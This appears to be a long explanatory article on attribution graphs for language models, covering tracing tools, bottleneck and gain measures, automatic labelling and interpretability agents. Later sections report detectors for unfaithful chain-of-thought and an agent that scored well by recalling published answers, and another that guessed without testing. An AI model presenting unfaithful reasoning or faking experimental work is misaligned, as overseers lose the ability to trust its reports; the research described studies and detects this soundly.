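Researchers outside Anthropic can make and read these graphs with *circuit-tracer*, the open-source library from Hanna and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original method. It uses the interface that Ameisen and colleagues developed, which has four panes:

- the whole graph, with a control for how much to filter out
- the nodes that most affect the selected node and those it most affects
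- the selected feature's example texts and promoted tokens, with a space for a label
- the pinned nodes, which the user can combine into supernodes

The interface hides most of the detail until the user selects a node, because hundreds of features and their example texts would not fit on a screen. The page's URL stores the pinned nodes, groups and labels, so researchers can share their interpretation of the graph by sending a link, or extract the features from the URL to use in an intervention. Anthropic's internal version has analysis tools that the public one lacks.

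Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They found "Texas" features in its graph for the Dallas prompt and "California" features in its graph for a prompt about Oakland. They then multiplied the "Texas" activations by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their activations on the Oakland prompt, across layers 16 to 21. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, at 30%. The result supports the idea that a second model uses an intermediate step, although it also took very large changes to the activations.

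The library can keep an intervention in place while the model generates a longer text. Gemma 2 2B normally continues the Spanish sentence "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" in Spanish. When Hanna and colleagues multiplied the activations of its "Spanish" features by −2 throughout generation, the model continued in English.

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, offers the same process without programming. Anthropic announced the website's graph interface together with the library in May 2025. According to Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, the library first supported Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model, and later added Qwen3-4B. By November 2025, the library had transcoders for Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The website made new graphs only for Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, but users could also run interventions, see labels written by a language model,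 and save and share graphs.

Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B, a small model, and up to 40 GB for larger models. Gemma 2 2B runs on the free version of Google Colab, a service for running code on Google's computers.

The greater obstacle is often getting the transcoders, which *circuit-tracer* does not train. In November 2025, its ready-made cross-layer transcoders covered only Gemma 2 2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. A researcher would have to train them for any other model, and *CLT-Forge*, released in March 2026, is designed for this. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training two million cross-layer features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor, and that training five million for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours. A researcher needs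 to do this training only once for each model and can then make any number of graphs.

### How long a reading takes and how often it works

After computing a graph, a researcher still has to interpret it. In its summary of the original research, Anthropic estimated that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues warn that their interface takes time to learn, so new users will probably need longer. Software can suggest labels, but in November 2025 Hanna and colleagues still described labelling and grouping as "highly manual".

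Researchers spend many of these hours without finding a useful explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If failed readings took as long as successful ones, each success would take the time of about four readings, but a researcher may abandon a hopeless graph early.

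The figure of one quarter is a rough estimate, and the researchers themselves decided what counted as satisfying. They say the success rate is hard to measure precisely and the examples they published are successes. They believe they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms even in those cases. The success rate could be quite different for other models, other types of prompt or less experienced readers.

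The public tools have no comparable success rate, because nobody has counted how many of the graphs made on Neuronpedia led to an explanation. Users had made more than 7,000 by the time of the joint report from Anthropic and the other organisations. In that report, Lindsey and colleagues say that outside groups reproduced many of the original findings and that their graphs were generally sensible, with some uninterpretable parts and missing pieces. In many other cases, the graphs had too many error nodes for researchers to trace the important circuits. The mechanisms in small open models were also often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

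A successful reading of an attribution graph can still leave many questions open. In one study in the joint report, the interpretability company Goodfire graphed how GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer has to be greater than 11. Some features were active only when the starting year ended in a number close to 11, and they promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Others promoted large numbers whatever the starting year was. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which seems useless for this task.

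These features explain much of how GPT-2 handles 1711, but a different starting year could activate different ones. Goodfire's researchers suggest comparing graphs for many related prompts to find the model's general method. With current tools, a researcher would have to label and group the features in each graph separately, so even ten prompts could take several days.

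## How are bottlenecks and amplification found?

A researcher finds a bottleneck by calculating how much of the flow to an output passes through a node or small set of nodes. To find amplification, the researcher compares a signal's strength at the start and end of a path. The normalised edge weights underlying a pruned graph are enough to find bottlenecks, but finding amplification also requires raw edge weights or activations.

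### Measuring a bottleneck

The simplest measure is a node's influence on the logit, the same score that ranks nodes for pruning. In a graph with one logit, a node's influence is also the probability that a backward walk from the logit passes through it, if the walk chooses each incoming edge with a probability equal to that edge's share. In the earlier five-edge graph, where tokens T1 and T2 feed features F1 and F2, which feed the logit L, F1 has an influence of 0.75, so three quarters of the measured flow passes through it.

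A late feature such as "say DAG" often has a large share because it sits next to the output. The same share in a middle layer is more interesting. The shares of several nodes can't be added, because their paths overlap. For example, every path from T1 goes through F1, so T1 and F1 together carry only 0.75 of the flow.

A stricter measure is the smallest set of nodes whose removal cuts every path from the tokens to the logit. Removing F1 alone leaves the route from T2 through F2, so the smallest set of features is F1 and F2. Such a set can be found by giving each node a capacity of 1 and calculating the maximum flow, a method Abnar and Zuidema applied to attention weights. However, this measure treats weak and strong paths alike. Tokens can also have direct edges to the logit, which removing features does not cut. The researcher has to drop weak edges first, and the result depends on the cut-off.

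Betweenness counts how many of the shortest paths between other nodes go through a given node. When several paths between two nodes tie for shortest, each counts as an equal fraction of one. For paths from a token to L, F1 scores 1.5 because it lies on T1's only path and on one of T2's two equally short paths. F2 scores 0.5. To account for strength, the researcher can set each edge's length to minus the logarithm of its share, which makes the strongest path the shortest. T2's shortest path then goes through F2, with a strength of 0.25, compared with 0.1875 through F1.

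| Measure | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on L | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Betweenness, with all edges equally long | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Betweenness, counting only the strongest path from each token | 1 | 1 |
| Member of the smallest cut | Yes | Yes |

Influence is usually a better measure than betweenness of how much passes through a node in a transformer, because a signal travels along every route at once and betweenness is suited to traffic that takes the single best route. The smallest cut shows whether another route exists.

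Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence but don't describe betweenness or minimum cuts. To calculate those, a researcher has to export the nodes and edge weights and run a general graph program on them, preferably before pruning.

### Why a bottleneck may have bypasses

Pruning can create a bottleneck that the full graph does not have. In the full five-edge graph, a quarter of the flow bypasses F1. Once pruning removes F2, F1 carries all the flow and the smallest cut shrinks to F1 alone.

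Grouping features can have the same effect. If a researcher combines six parallel "say D_" features into one supernode, the diagram shows one box that carries everything, even though suppressing any one feature would leave the other five active.

Even the full graph can miss a bypass. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a signal that passes through one seems to start there. The graph also leaves out changes in attention patterns. Other parts of the model may compensate when a node is removed. A researcher can check a bottleneck by recalculating its share in the unpruned graph and then suppressing it in the original model.

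### Measuring amplification

Amplification, or gain, is the factor by which a signal grows between the start and end of a path. In an attribution graph, the gain of a single step is the edge weight divided by the source's activation, if the target has no other input and is above its threshold. The gain of the whole path is the product of the gains of its steps.

Suppose a token feeds F1, F1 feeds F2, and F2 feeds the logit, with edge weights of 1, 5 and 25. F1's activation is 1 and F2's is 5, so each of the last two steps has a gain of 5. In a second chain, all three edges have a weight of 1 and the signal does not grow.

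| | Growing chain | Constant chain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw edge weights | 1, 5, 25 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Edge weights after normalising | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Influence of each node on the logit | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from F1 to the logit | 25 | 1 |

Each node has only one input, so that input's share is 1 whatever its size. A picture based on shares would look the same for both chains. To reveal amplification, it also has to show raw edge weights or activations.

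Comparing activations alone can give the wrong amplification figure when a node has several inputs. If F2 received another 20 from elsewhere, its activation would rise to 25, but F1's signal would still have grown only fivefold. Dividing the edge weight by the source's activation gives the right figure.

The gain of a single step also depends on how the transcoder scales its features. Doubling F2's encoder vector and threshold while halving its decoder vectors would leave the transcoder's output unchanged, but the edge weights would become 1, 10 and 25, and the two gains would become 10 and 2.5. Their product would still be 25, so the gain over the whole path is more reliable than the gain at any one feature.

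### Growth of the residual stream

The residual stream usually gets longer from layer to layer, so a signal can stay the same size and still weaken relative to the rest of the stream. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured this growth in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers. The stream's norm (its length as a vector) grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, making it about 4.9 times as long over those 36 layers.

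Because each layer rescales the stream before reading it, a vector that the model writes at layer 5 and never repeats has about a fifth of its original relative strength by layer 41. Later layers have to write the vector again to keep its information readable. Ameisen and colleagues found similar growth in their 18-layer model and give this as one reason features for the same thing appear in many layers.

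Some of the growth follows from geometry. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that adding vectors tends to lengthen the stream unless they systematically oppose it. For example, two perpendicular vectors of lengths 4 and 3 add up to one of length 5. But Heimersheim and Turner calculated that in GPT2-XL, additions unrelated to the stream's direction would produce far less growth than observed. The layers' outputs must therefore point partly in the stream's direction. This is consistent with the layers restating some of the stream's content, but does not prove that they do.

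The outputs also have to grow, even though normalisation keeps the inputs about the same size. Heimersheim and Turner found that the attention heads' weight matrices grew at roughly the same rate as the attention outputs. When they fed random vectors of a fixed size to the MLPs, the outputs of layers 30 to 43 grew with depth too. Much of the growth therefore seems to come from the trained weights.

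The purpose of this growth is less certain. Heimersheim and Turner guess that layers write new information at a slightly greater size to outweigh the old, because erasing the old is difficult. To erase a vector v, a layer would have to write −v, but normalisation hides the stream's scale, so the layer can't easily get the size right. They were surprised to find that the norm falls in some models from the research group EleutherAI, possibly because those models can predict the scale well enough to cancel old information.

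*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that, in transformers that normalise each layer's input, the final values grow at most exponentially with the number of layers. This upper bound doesn't show that exponential growth occurs.

Some designers treat the growth as a fault. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the developers of the Kimi models call each layer's shrinking share "dilution" and replace the plain sum with a weighted mixture of earlier layers' outputs. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists other remedies, such as scaling down each layer's input or normalising its output. These designs may reduce the need to restate information, so repeated features might be less common in the models' graphs.

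### The Copenhagen chain

The choice of transcoder affects how amplification appears. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark", Ameisen and colleagues used per-layer transcoders and found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With cross-layer transcoders, the chain collapsed to features in layer 1. One cross-layer feature can keep the signal strong in all the later layers, which would otherwise take a series of per-layer features.

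Collapsed chains like this help explain the shorter average path for the capital-city analogy (2.3 steps instead of 3.7). The average weights each path by its influence. A graph can contain a seven-step chain and still have a much lower average because shorter paths also carry influence.

Collapsing the near-copies of a feature into one makes the graph easier to read, because researchers don't have to recognise and group them. It also reduces the risk that a single missing feature will stop a researcher from tracing the signal back to the prompt. If a transcoder had a 90% chance of capturing each feature in a chain of seven, it would capture all seven only 48% of the time (0.9⁷).

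The cross-layer graph also cannot show how the signal stays strong. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and features for the two places then reinforce each other through later layers. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful because it replaces this process with a shortcut.

A researcher could recover some of the lost detail by splitting a cross-layer edge into the contributions from each layer where its source writes. This would show where the repeated writing has an effect, but not whether a Denmark feature helped to trigger it.

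### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Amplification can also occur in the backward pass during training, where it affects how well the early layers learn. In a network with one unit per layer, let h₀ be the value entering the first layer and hₙ the output of layer n. The derivative of the loss with respect to h₀ is

∂loss/∂h₀ = ∂loss/∂hₙ × ∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁ × … × ∂h₁/∂h₀

If every layer multiplies the gradient by 0.8, fifty layers multiply it by 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014, and it vanishes. With a factor of 1.2 per layer, they multiply it by 1.2⁵⁰ ≈ 9,100, and it explodes. In wider networks, each factor is a matrix that may stretch some directions and shrink others, so the gradient can vanish in some directions while exploding in others.

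*Gradient flow in neural networks* (2025), a short blog post, argues that a shrinking gradient is easier to see in a formula than in a drawing. In a drawn graph, the derivative beside each connection looks reasonable, and the reader has to multiply them to notice the problem. The post's three-layer example uses the sigmoid activation function, whose derivative is never more than 0.25, so three of those derivatives alone multiply the gradient by at most 0.016.

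A residual stream helps gradients reach earlier layers because each layer adds its output to its input. The derivative of x + f(x) is 1 + f′(x), so the gradient has a direct route back with a factor of 1. If f′ is 0.1 in every layer, fifty layers multiply the gradient by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Without the direct route, they would multiply it by 0.1⁵⁰.

Engineers look for bottlenecks and amplification by plotting the size of the loss gradient for each layer's weights. If the gradient shrinks by a constant factor of 0.8 with each layer back from the output, a logarithmic axis shows a straight line falling towards the early layers. On an ordinary axis, layers more than about twenty steps from the output would all look close to zero. A layer with more weights can have a larger total gradient, which makes layers harder to compare. Some training programs divide each derivative by a running estimate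 of its usual size, so a small gradient does not always cause a small change in the weights.

*RNNbow* (Cashman, Patterson and colleagues, 2018) provides a more detailed picture for recurrent networks. These networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry a hidden state forward, using the same weights at every step. In "The man bought a toy for his dog", the network can learn to connect "his" to "man" only if the gradient from its prediction of "his" reaches back five steps.

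Ordinary backpropagation adds the gradients from all the predictions together. RNNbow keeps them separate and draws a stacked bar at each step, with one segment for each prediction that contributed to the gradient there. The darkest segment comes from the prediction at that step, and lighter ones come from predictions up to five steps ahead. Hovering over a segment highlights the others from the same prediction, showing how far the gradient travels before it fades, which the researchers call the gradient horizon.

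Cashman and colleagues trained a small network on the Linux kernel's source code to write C one character at a time. Early in training, the bars were mostly dark, so nearly all the learning came from nearby predictions. Later bars had more light segments, which suggests that the network was learning longer connections. The largest gradient they recorded came from a mistake in a loop, where the network predicted "a" instead of an opening bracket.

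RNNbow keeps the gradients separate for only one batch in every hundred, because doing so takes much more computation. It also averages over the hidden units, which could hide one unit with an unusually long memory. It draws only one layer and a few hundred batches, and is meant for non-experts with small networks.

### Why important parts can have weak gradients

A weak training gradient doesn't show that a part is unimportant. Suppose a trained model chooses between two tokens and gives the right one a probability of 0.99. The derivative of the loss with respect to the difference between their logits is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. At a probability of 0.5, it would be −0.5, fifty times as large. Suppose also that one part supplies the whole difference, about 4.6. Removing that part would leave the two tokens equally likely, but its gradient is tiny because the right token's probability is already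 close to 1.

Averaging gradients over examples makes this worse because, near the end of training, the derivatives from different examples largely cancel. Even weights the model relies on can then have an average gradient close to zero.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the magnitude of the residual stream has little effect on the forward calculation, where layers read a normalised stream, but a considerable effect on the backward one. If the stream becomes ten times as long without changing direction, the next layer reads almost the same input. A fixed small change to the stream then changes that input by only a tenth as much, so the derivative falls to a tenth. Multiplying the derivative by the part's value corrects for this if the value has grown by the same factor.

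### Using information flow to choose interventions

Information flow can also be a statistical measure of what a part's activity reveals, calculated without derivatives. Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested whether this measure predicts the effect of removing connections. Their motive came from neuroscience, where trying every intervention on a brain would be impractical.

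They adapted a definition from *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019). For a chosen message M, such as a person's sex, the flow at a node V is

F(V) = max over S of I(M; X(V) | X(S))

X(V) is the node's activation and S is any set of nodes in the same layer. I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing X(V) reduces uncertainty about M when the activations in S are already known. Including S matters when two nodes carry a message jointly. For example, if M is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, either bit gives information about M only when the other is known. Venkatesh and colleagues calculate the flow along an edge by multiplying the flow at its source node by the absolute value of the edge's weight.

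A node can carry a lot of information about M and still have no effect if all its outgoing weights are zero. Another node can carry no information about M but control whether a later node passes that information on. Venkatesh and colleagues use these two cases to explain why experiments were needed to test whether information flow predicts a node's effect.

They trained 100 networks with different starting weights on each of several tasks. One task was to predict whether a person in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000, using data they had skewed to strengthen the link between income and sex. For each edge, they measured the flow of information about the right answer and about the person's sex, then removed the edge and recorded the change in accuracy and bias. The table gives the correlations between flow and these changes. A positive number means that a larger flow went with a larger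 fall in accuracy or bias.

| Task and hidden layers | Accuracy, first layer tested | Accuracy, last layer | Bias, first layer tested | Bias, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, 1 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Census, 1 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Census, 2 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| Handwritten digits, 5 | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

The best correlation, 0.77, accounts for about 59% of the variation in the effects. Predictions for the last layer were poor, possibly because two output units represent the same yes-or-no answer, so removing an edge to one of them leaves the other intact.

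The measure was more useful for choosing what to weaken. On the artificial data, Venkatesh and colleagues gradually reduced the weights with the most bias flow relative to accuracy flow. Bias fell by almost 10 percentage points, while accuracy fell by about 2. On the smaller census network, this ranking gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than choosing edges or nodes at random. Reversing the ranking did worse than random choice.

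They also ranked whole paths, scoring each by its weakest edge. On the larger census network, this worked about as well as ranking edges one by one.

Venkatesh and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title, but they tested tiny networks. The census networks had three units in each hidden layer, and the digit network had six. Even in the digit network, flow hardly predicted the effect of removing a single edge, although weakening many edges or nodes together still reduced bias faster than accuracy. Predicting the effect of removing a single edge would probably be even harder in a language model, where most connections have far less effect on the output.

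## Can software label and read the graphs?

Software can label the features in an attribution graph and sort them into groups called supernodes, in one case for about five cents a graph. On most tests so far, these groups do about as well as groups made by hand. Software is much less reliable at explaining how the groups produce an answer. Other programs use the graph as data without explaining it, for example to predict whether a model's written reasoning is sound.

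### Trying features on extra prompts

A single prompt often leaves a feature's role unclear. In Gemma 2 2B's graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature in layer 20 is most active on "is". It might detect that word or help choose the next one. Probe prompting, a method first released in November 2025, settles such cases by running the model on four or five similar prompts that a language model writes. On those prompts, the feature also peaked on "as" and "the", and responded most strongly to "the" just before "capital city". The software therefore labels it "Say (capital)".

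The current version of *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) uses fixed rules to give each feature one of four roles. A feature that keeps peaking on the same content word is a detector for that word, and one that peaks on several related words represents a broader concept. A feature whose activity is spread over the whole prompt represents a relation. A feature that peaks on small grammatical words and lies in layer 7 or above promotes a nearby content word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode, and a researcher who disagrees with a grouping can look up the rule that produced it.

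The software put 458 of the 1,182 features in the Dallas graph into eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A hand-made version on Neuronpedia scores 0.70 and 0.30 but has only 21 features. A subgraph with 22 times as many features would probably score higher however they were grouped, so interventions are a better test of the grouping.

Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups of features for one fact, amplified the groups for another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. In a prompt about Fort Wayne, for example, they suppressed features for Indiana and its capital and amplified features for Minnesota and its capital. As a control, they used random features from the same layers.

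| Question | Pairs tested | Success with labelled groups | Success with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book a character appears in | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

In the 49 swaps that should have produced "Austin", the software's groups succeeded 40 times and the hand-made groups 38 times. The hand-made groups supplied only the Texas side, because nobody had annotated the other 49 states. Amplifying the features with the most influence succeeded at most 6 times, so the labels identify something that influence alone does not.

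These success rates are best cases, because the researchers tried seven combinations of groups for each pair, searched for a strength that worked, and counted any success. They ran a similar search on the random features, so the gap between the two columns is still informative. But some of the combinations include the group that promotes the answer directly. Getting "Austin" by amplifying "Say (Austin)" supports that label without showing that the model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step.

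The control also confirms that suppressing features is a weaker test than replacing them. For three of the four questions, random features weakened the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they did not steer the model to any particular new answer.

### Grouping neurons by cause and effect

Example texts show where a feature or neuron is active, but they may miss the earlier words that activated it and its effects on later ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe each neuron in a graph by two lists of numbers instead. For a neuron with activation n, the entries are

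input(i) = x(i)·∂n/∂x(i)

output(j) = n·∂L(j)/∂n

Here x(i) is the vector for token i, and L(j) is the logit of a possible next token j. The input list shows how much each prompt token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the output list shows how much the neuron contributes to each logit.

The software then compares every pair of neurons. Let a be the cosine similarity of their input lists (1 if they point in the same direction, −1 if they point in opposite directions) and b the same for their output lists. After setting negative values to zero, it calculates

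similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

and averages over the prompts in which both neurons appear. Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words, with a = 0.9, but have little in common in their effects, with b = 0.1. Their similarity is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If one raises the score of "Austin" and the other lowers it, b is negative and the similarity is 0. A clustering algorithm then forms the groups. In a set of questions about state capitals, this kept neurons with opposite effects apart almost perfectly, while a standard clustering method mixed them in about 10% of the pairs within a group.

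To label a group, one language model writes descriptions and another tries to predict the numbers in the lists from each description alone. Each description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers. Arora and colleagues compared the software with an expert on eight groups that people had formed by hand. For inputs, the software's descriptions averaged 0.77 and the expert's averaged 0.78. For outputs, the software's averaged 0.81 and the expert's averaged 0.65. However, the software had an advantage on this score because it wrote 20 descriptions for each group and kept the one that scored highest.

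The researchers also tried the whole system on a practical problem. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes gives dangerous medical advice when a hurried user complains of "ridiculous" advice and asks about leftover pills. ADAG sorted the neurons involved into 20 groups, using about 150 variants of the prompt. The researchers then turned off or doubled one group at a time and had another model judge 50 answers. With no group changed, 28% of answers were harmful.

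| Software's label for the group | Harmful answers, group off | Harmful answers, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The groups clearly matter, and the "pills safety redirect" group behaves as its label suggests. Other labels are misleading. Turning off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, and turning off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what their names suggest. One possible reason is that it is hard to infer what a group does from a description of the words it responds to. Large changes can also damage the model in general. With the "safety redirect" group off, 21% of answers were incoherent, compared with 5% normally.

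### Letting a language model sort the descriptions

The simplest system uses a language model for the whole job. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave GPT-5 mini five example texts for each feature, along with the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses, and asked for a short description. The model then sorted the descriptions of the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigned the rest in batches, and made a final pass to merge or drop groups. Annotating a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features cost about 5 cents, and annotating a graph of about 585 features cost about 60 cents. A person may need one or two hours to annotate a graph fully.

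Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs of Gemma 2 2B that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to it. In the other, it had to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the group's features.

| Groups | Correct feature (chance 10%) | Correct texts (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 67% | 82% |
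| Software, 50 most influential features | 81% | 82% |
| Software, all features | 93% | 83% |
| Random | 22% | 55% |

The feature test favours the software because it checks whether descriptions match, which is how the software formed its groups. People often group features by their role in the graph instead. On the text test, the difference almost disappears, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the hand-made groups scored about one percentage point higher.

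In 97 of 100 graphs of questions about capitals, the software formed a group for the unstated state or country, such as Texas in the Dallas question. In two of the other three, it missed the relevant features, and in the third, pruning had removed them. Suppressing the state or country groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying them raised it.

Arithmetic gave a very different result. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers along two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran about 200 addition prompts through Gemma 2 2B and got 1,885 groups, but only 12 had names that described a step in the calculation. Most names referred to a symbol in the text, such as a digit or the plus sign, or to a vague tendency to output numbers. Gemma may add differently from Claude, but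 names like these would not show how it adds.

Yet the arithmetic groups scored 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. Those scores measure whether a group's members resemble one another, so a group of similar "digit" features passes easily. A few example texts are also a poor guide to arithmetic features, as Ameisen and colleagues found when they labelled theirs by hand.

The grouping step ignores each feature's layer, token position and edges. Suppose one feature for Texas is active on "Dallas" in an early layer, and another is active on "is" in a late layer. A person tracing the graph backwards would see that attention had moved information about Texas from "Dallas" to "is". Software that uses only the feature descriptions would put both features in a single "Texas" group, which hides that step and may combine a cause with its effect.

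Automatic labels make it possible to search many graphs for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for unfinished sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate them, and read the ten most promising themselves. Two seemed worth reporting. In one, the sentence "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" activated river features, although it doesn't mention water. Gemma continued with "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. This hypothesis is based on the labels and the continuation, and hasn't been tested with an intervention. Nobody knows how many interesting graphs the rating missed among the other 990.

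### Graph statistics as input to a classifier

A classifier can use a graph that no person has read. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a process called chain of thought. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), by Zhao and colleagues at Meta, introduced CRV, which builds an attribution graph for each reasoning step and predicts whether the step is correct. It reduces the graph to statistics, such as the number of active features, their activations and influence, and how densely they connect. An ordinary classifier then learns which values are associated with errors.

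Reasoning can also be correct but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built a detector for this, called CIE-Scorer. It has four steps:

1. In each sentence, find the tokens the model was least sure of and whose replacement would most change what follows.
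2. Trace a small attribution graph back from the last of these tokens.
3. Turn each graph into a vector with a neural network, and turn the residual stream for the same sentence into a comparable vector.
4. Measure the distance between the two sequences of vectors, including the links between sentences. A large distance counts as unfaithful.

The tests used reasoning from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table compares CIE-Scorer's accuracy with that of CRV, which Shen and colleagues retrained for this task, and of a language model that judges only the written text.

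| Questions | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Judge reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69% | Ran out of memory | 53% |
| Common misconceptions | 78% | 68% | 61% |
| Algebra | 77% | 63% | 74% |
| Biology | 78% | Ran out of memory | 70% |

(Another table in the same paper swaps the algebra and biology figures.) The graphs seem to add useful information, though on algebra the gain over reading the text alone is small. CRV's figures don't measure how well it finds incorrect steps, which was its original task.

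The detector works on some subjects it wasn't trained on. After training on biology, it matched the F1 score of a detector trained on logic when tested on logic questions. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are truly unfaithful with the share of unfaithful cases that get flagged. When the detector was trained on algebra and tested on another subject, or the reverse, it usually kept less than half of its normal score. Half of its normal score on algebra would be about 36, close to the 37 that random guessing achieved. A user with a new kind of question would therefore need new labelled examples.

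Those labels limit what the accuracy means. People assigned them from visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as a justification that seems made up after the fact, because nobody knows the model's actual steps. Shen and colleagues then trained the detector to give small distances to reasoning labelled faithful and large distances to the rest. The distance is a learned prediction of the human label, so a large distance isn't direct proof that the text and the computation disagree.

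### Agents that run their own experiments

A language-model agent can go beyond labelling by choosing experiments, running them and revising its explanation. In the studies so far, the agent starts with a circuit that researchers have already found and tries to work out what each attention head or MLP does. These studies haven't tested agents on graphs of transcoder features.

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 for *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. It could inspect attention patterns, read internal vectors as tokens, and patch in values from other prompts, and it ran about 14 such operations for each part. The researchers tested it on six circuits from earlier papers, and another model judged whether its explanations matched the published ones. The agent looked competitive with the human experts, but so did a much simpler system that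 received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one go.

One reason for caution is that an agent can score well by recalling a published explanation, without learning anything from its experiments. Haklay and colleagues found evidence that Claude had memorised the explanation of at least one circuit and could guess others from superficial clues.

The published answers can be wrong too. One paper described a head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that noticed this would have lost marks for disagreeing with the paper. Haklay and colleagues propose a different score that needs no expert answer. It is based on whether parts of the model are interchangeable in function, though they say it doesn't solve every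 problem.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the memory problem by using 84 small transformers, each trained to follow a known program, such as calculating what fraction of the letters so far are x. These programs supply the right answer for each of the 163 parts. Their agent, HyVE, observes a part, proposes a hypothesis and tests it by intervention, with up to three attempts.

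| Model behind the agent | Correct type of role | Description score (0 to 1) | Correct overall task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

There are only five role types, and always choosing the most common one would be right 44% of the time. The description scores are therefore more informative, and they are much lower.

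Testing was the weakest stage. The three commercial models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but their experiments often failed to run or tested only part of the hypothesis. One agent suggested that an MLP combined information from earlier words to detect spam. It then planned to disrupt the MLP only at the spam words, which could not show whether the earlier words mattered.

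A program can correctly identify what a circuit does without testing its answer. On 31 of the circuits, Khan and colleagues compared HyVE with Claude Code, a general programming agent that used the same model without HyVE's procedure. Both identified the overall task 77% of the time, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 4 cases, it guessed from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network.

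Success on small networks also did not predict success on a real one. Khan and colleagues gave the agents ten parts of a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude explained eight correctly and GPT-5.4 six. Gemini, which had the best description and task scores on the small networks, got one right and seven wrong, often because it mistook a signal that only accompanied the answer for a cause of it. Ten parts of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they show that an agent's explanations need checking even if it scores well on a benchmark.

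### What people still decide

Software can do most of the repetitive work of describing features and proposing groups, but people still make choices that shape the result. Arora and colleagues set the number of groups by hand, at 64 for the capitals and 20 for the medical prompts. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds in their rules on trial graphs and haven't measured how much small changes would matter. Patel and colleagues gave their model long instructions about what makes a useful group and told it to discard most groups about grammar, so grammar may have played a part even if the finished graph has no group for it.

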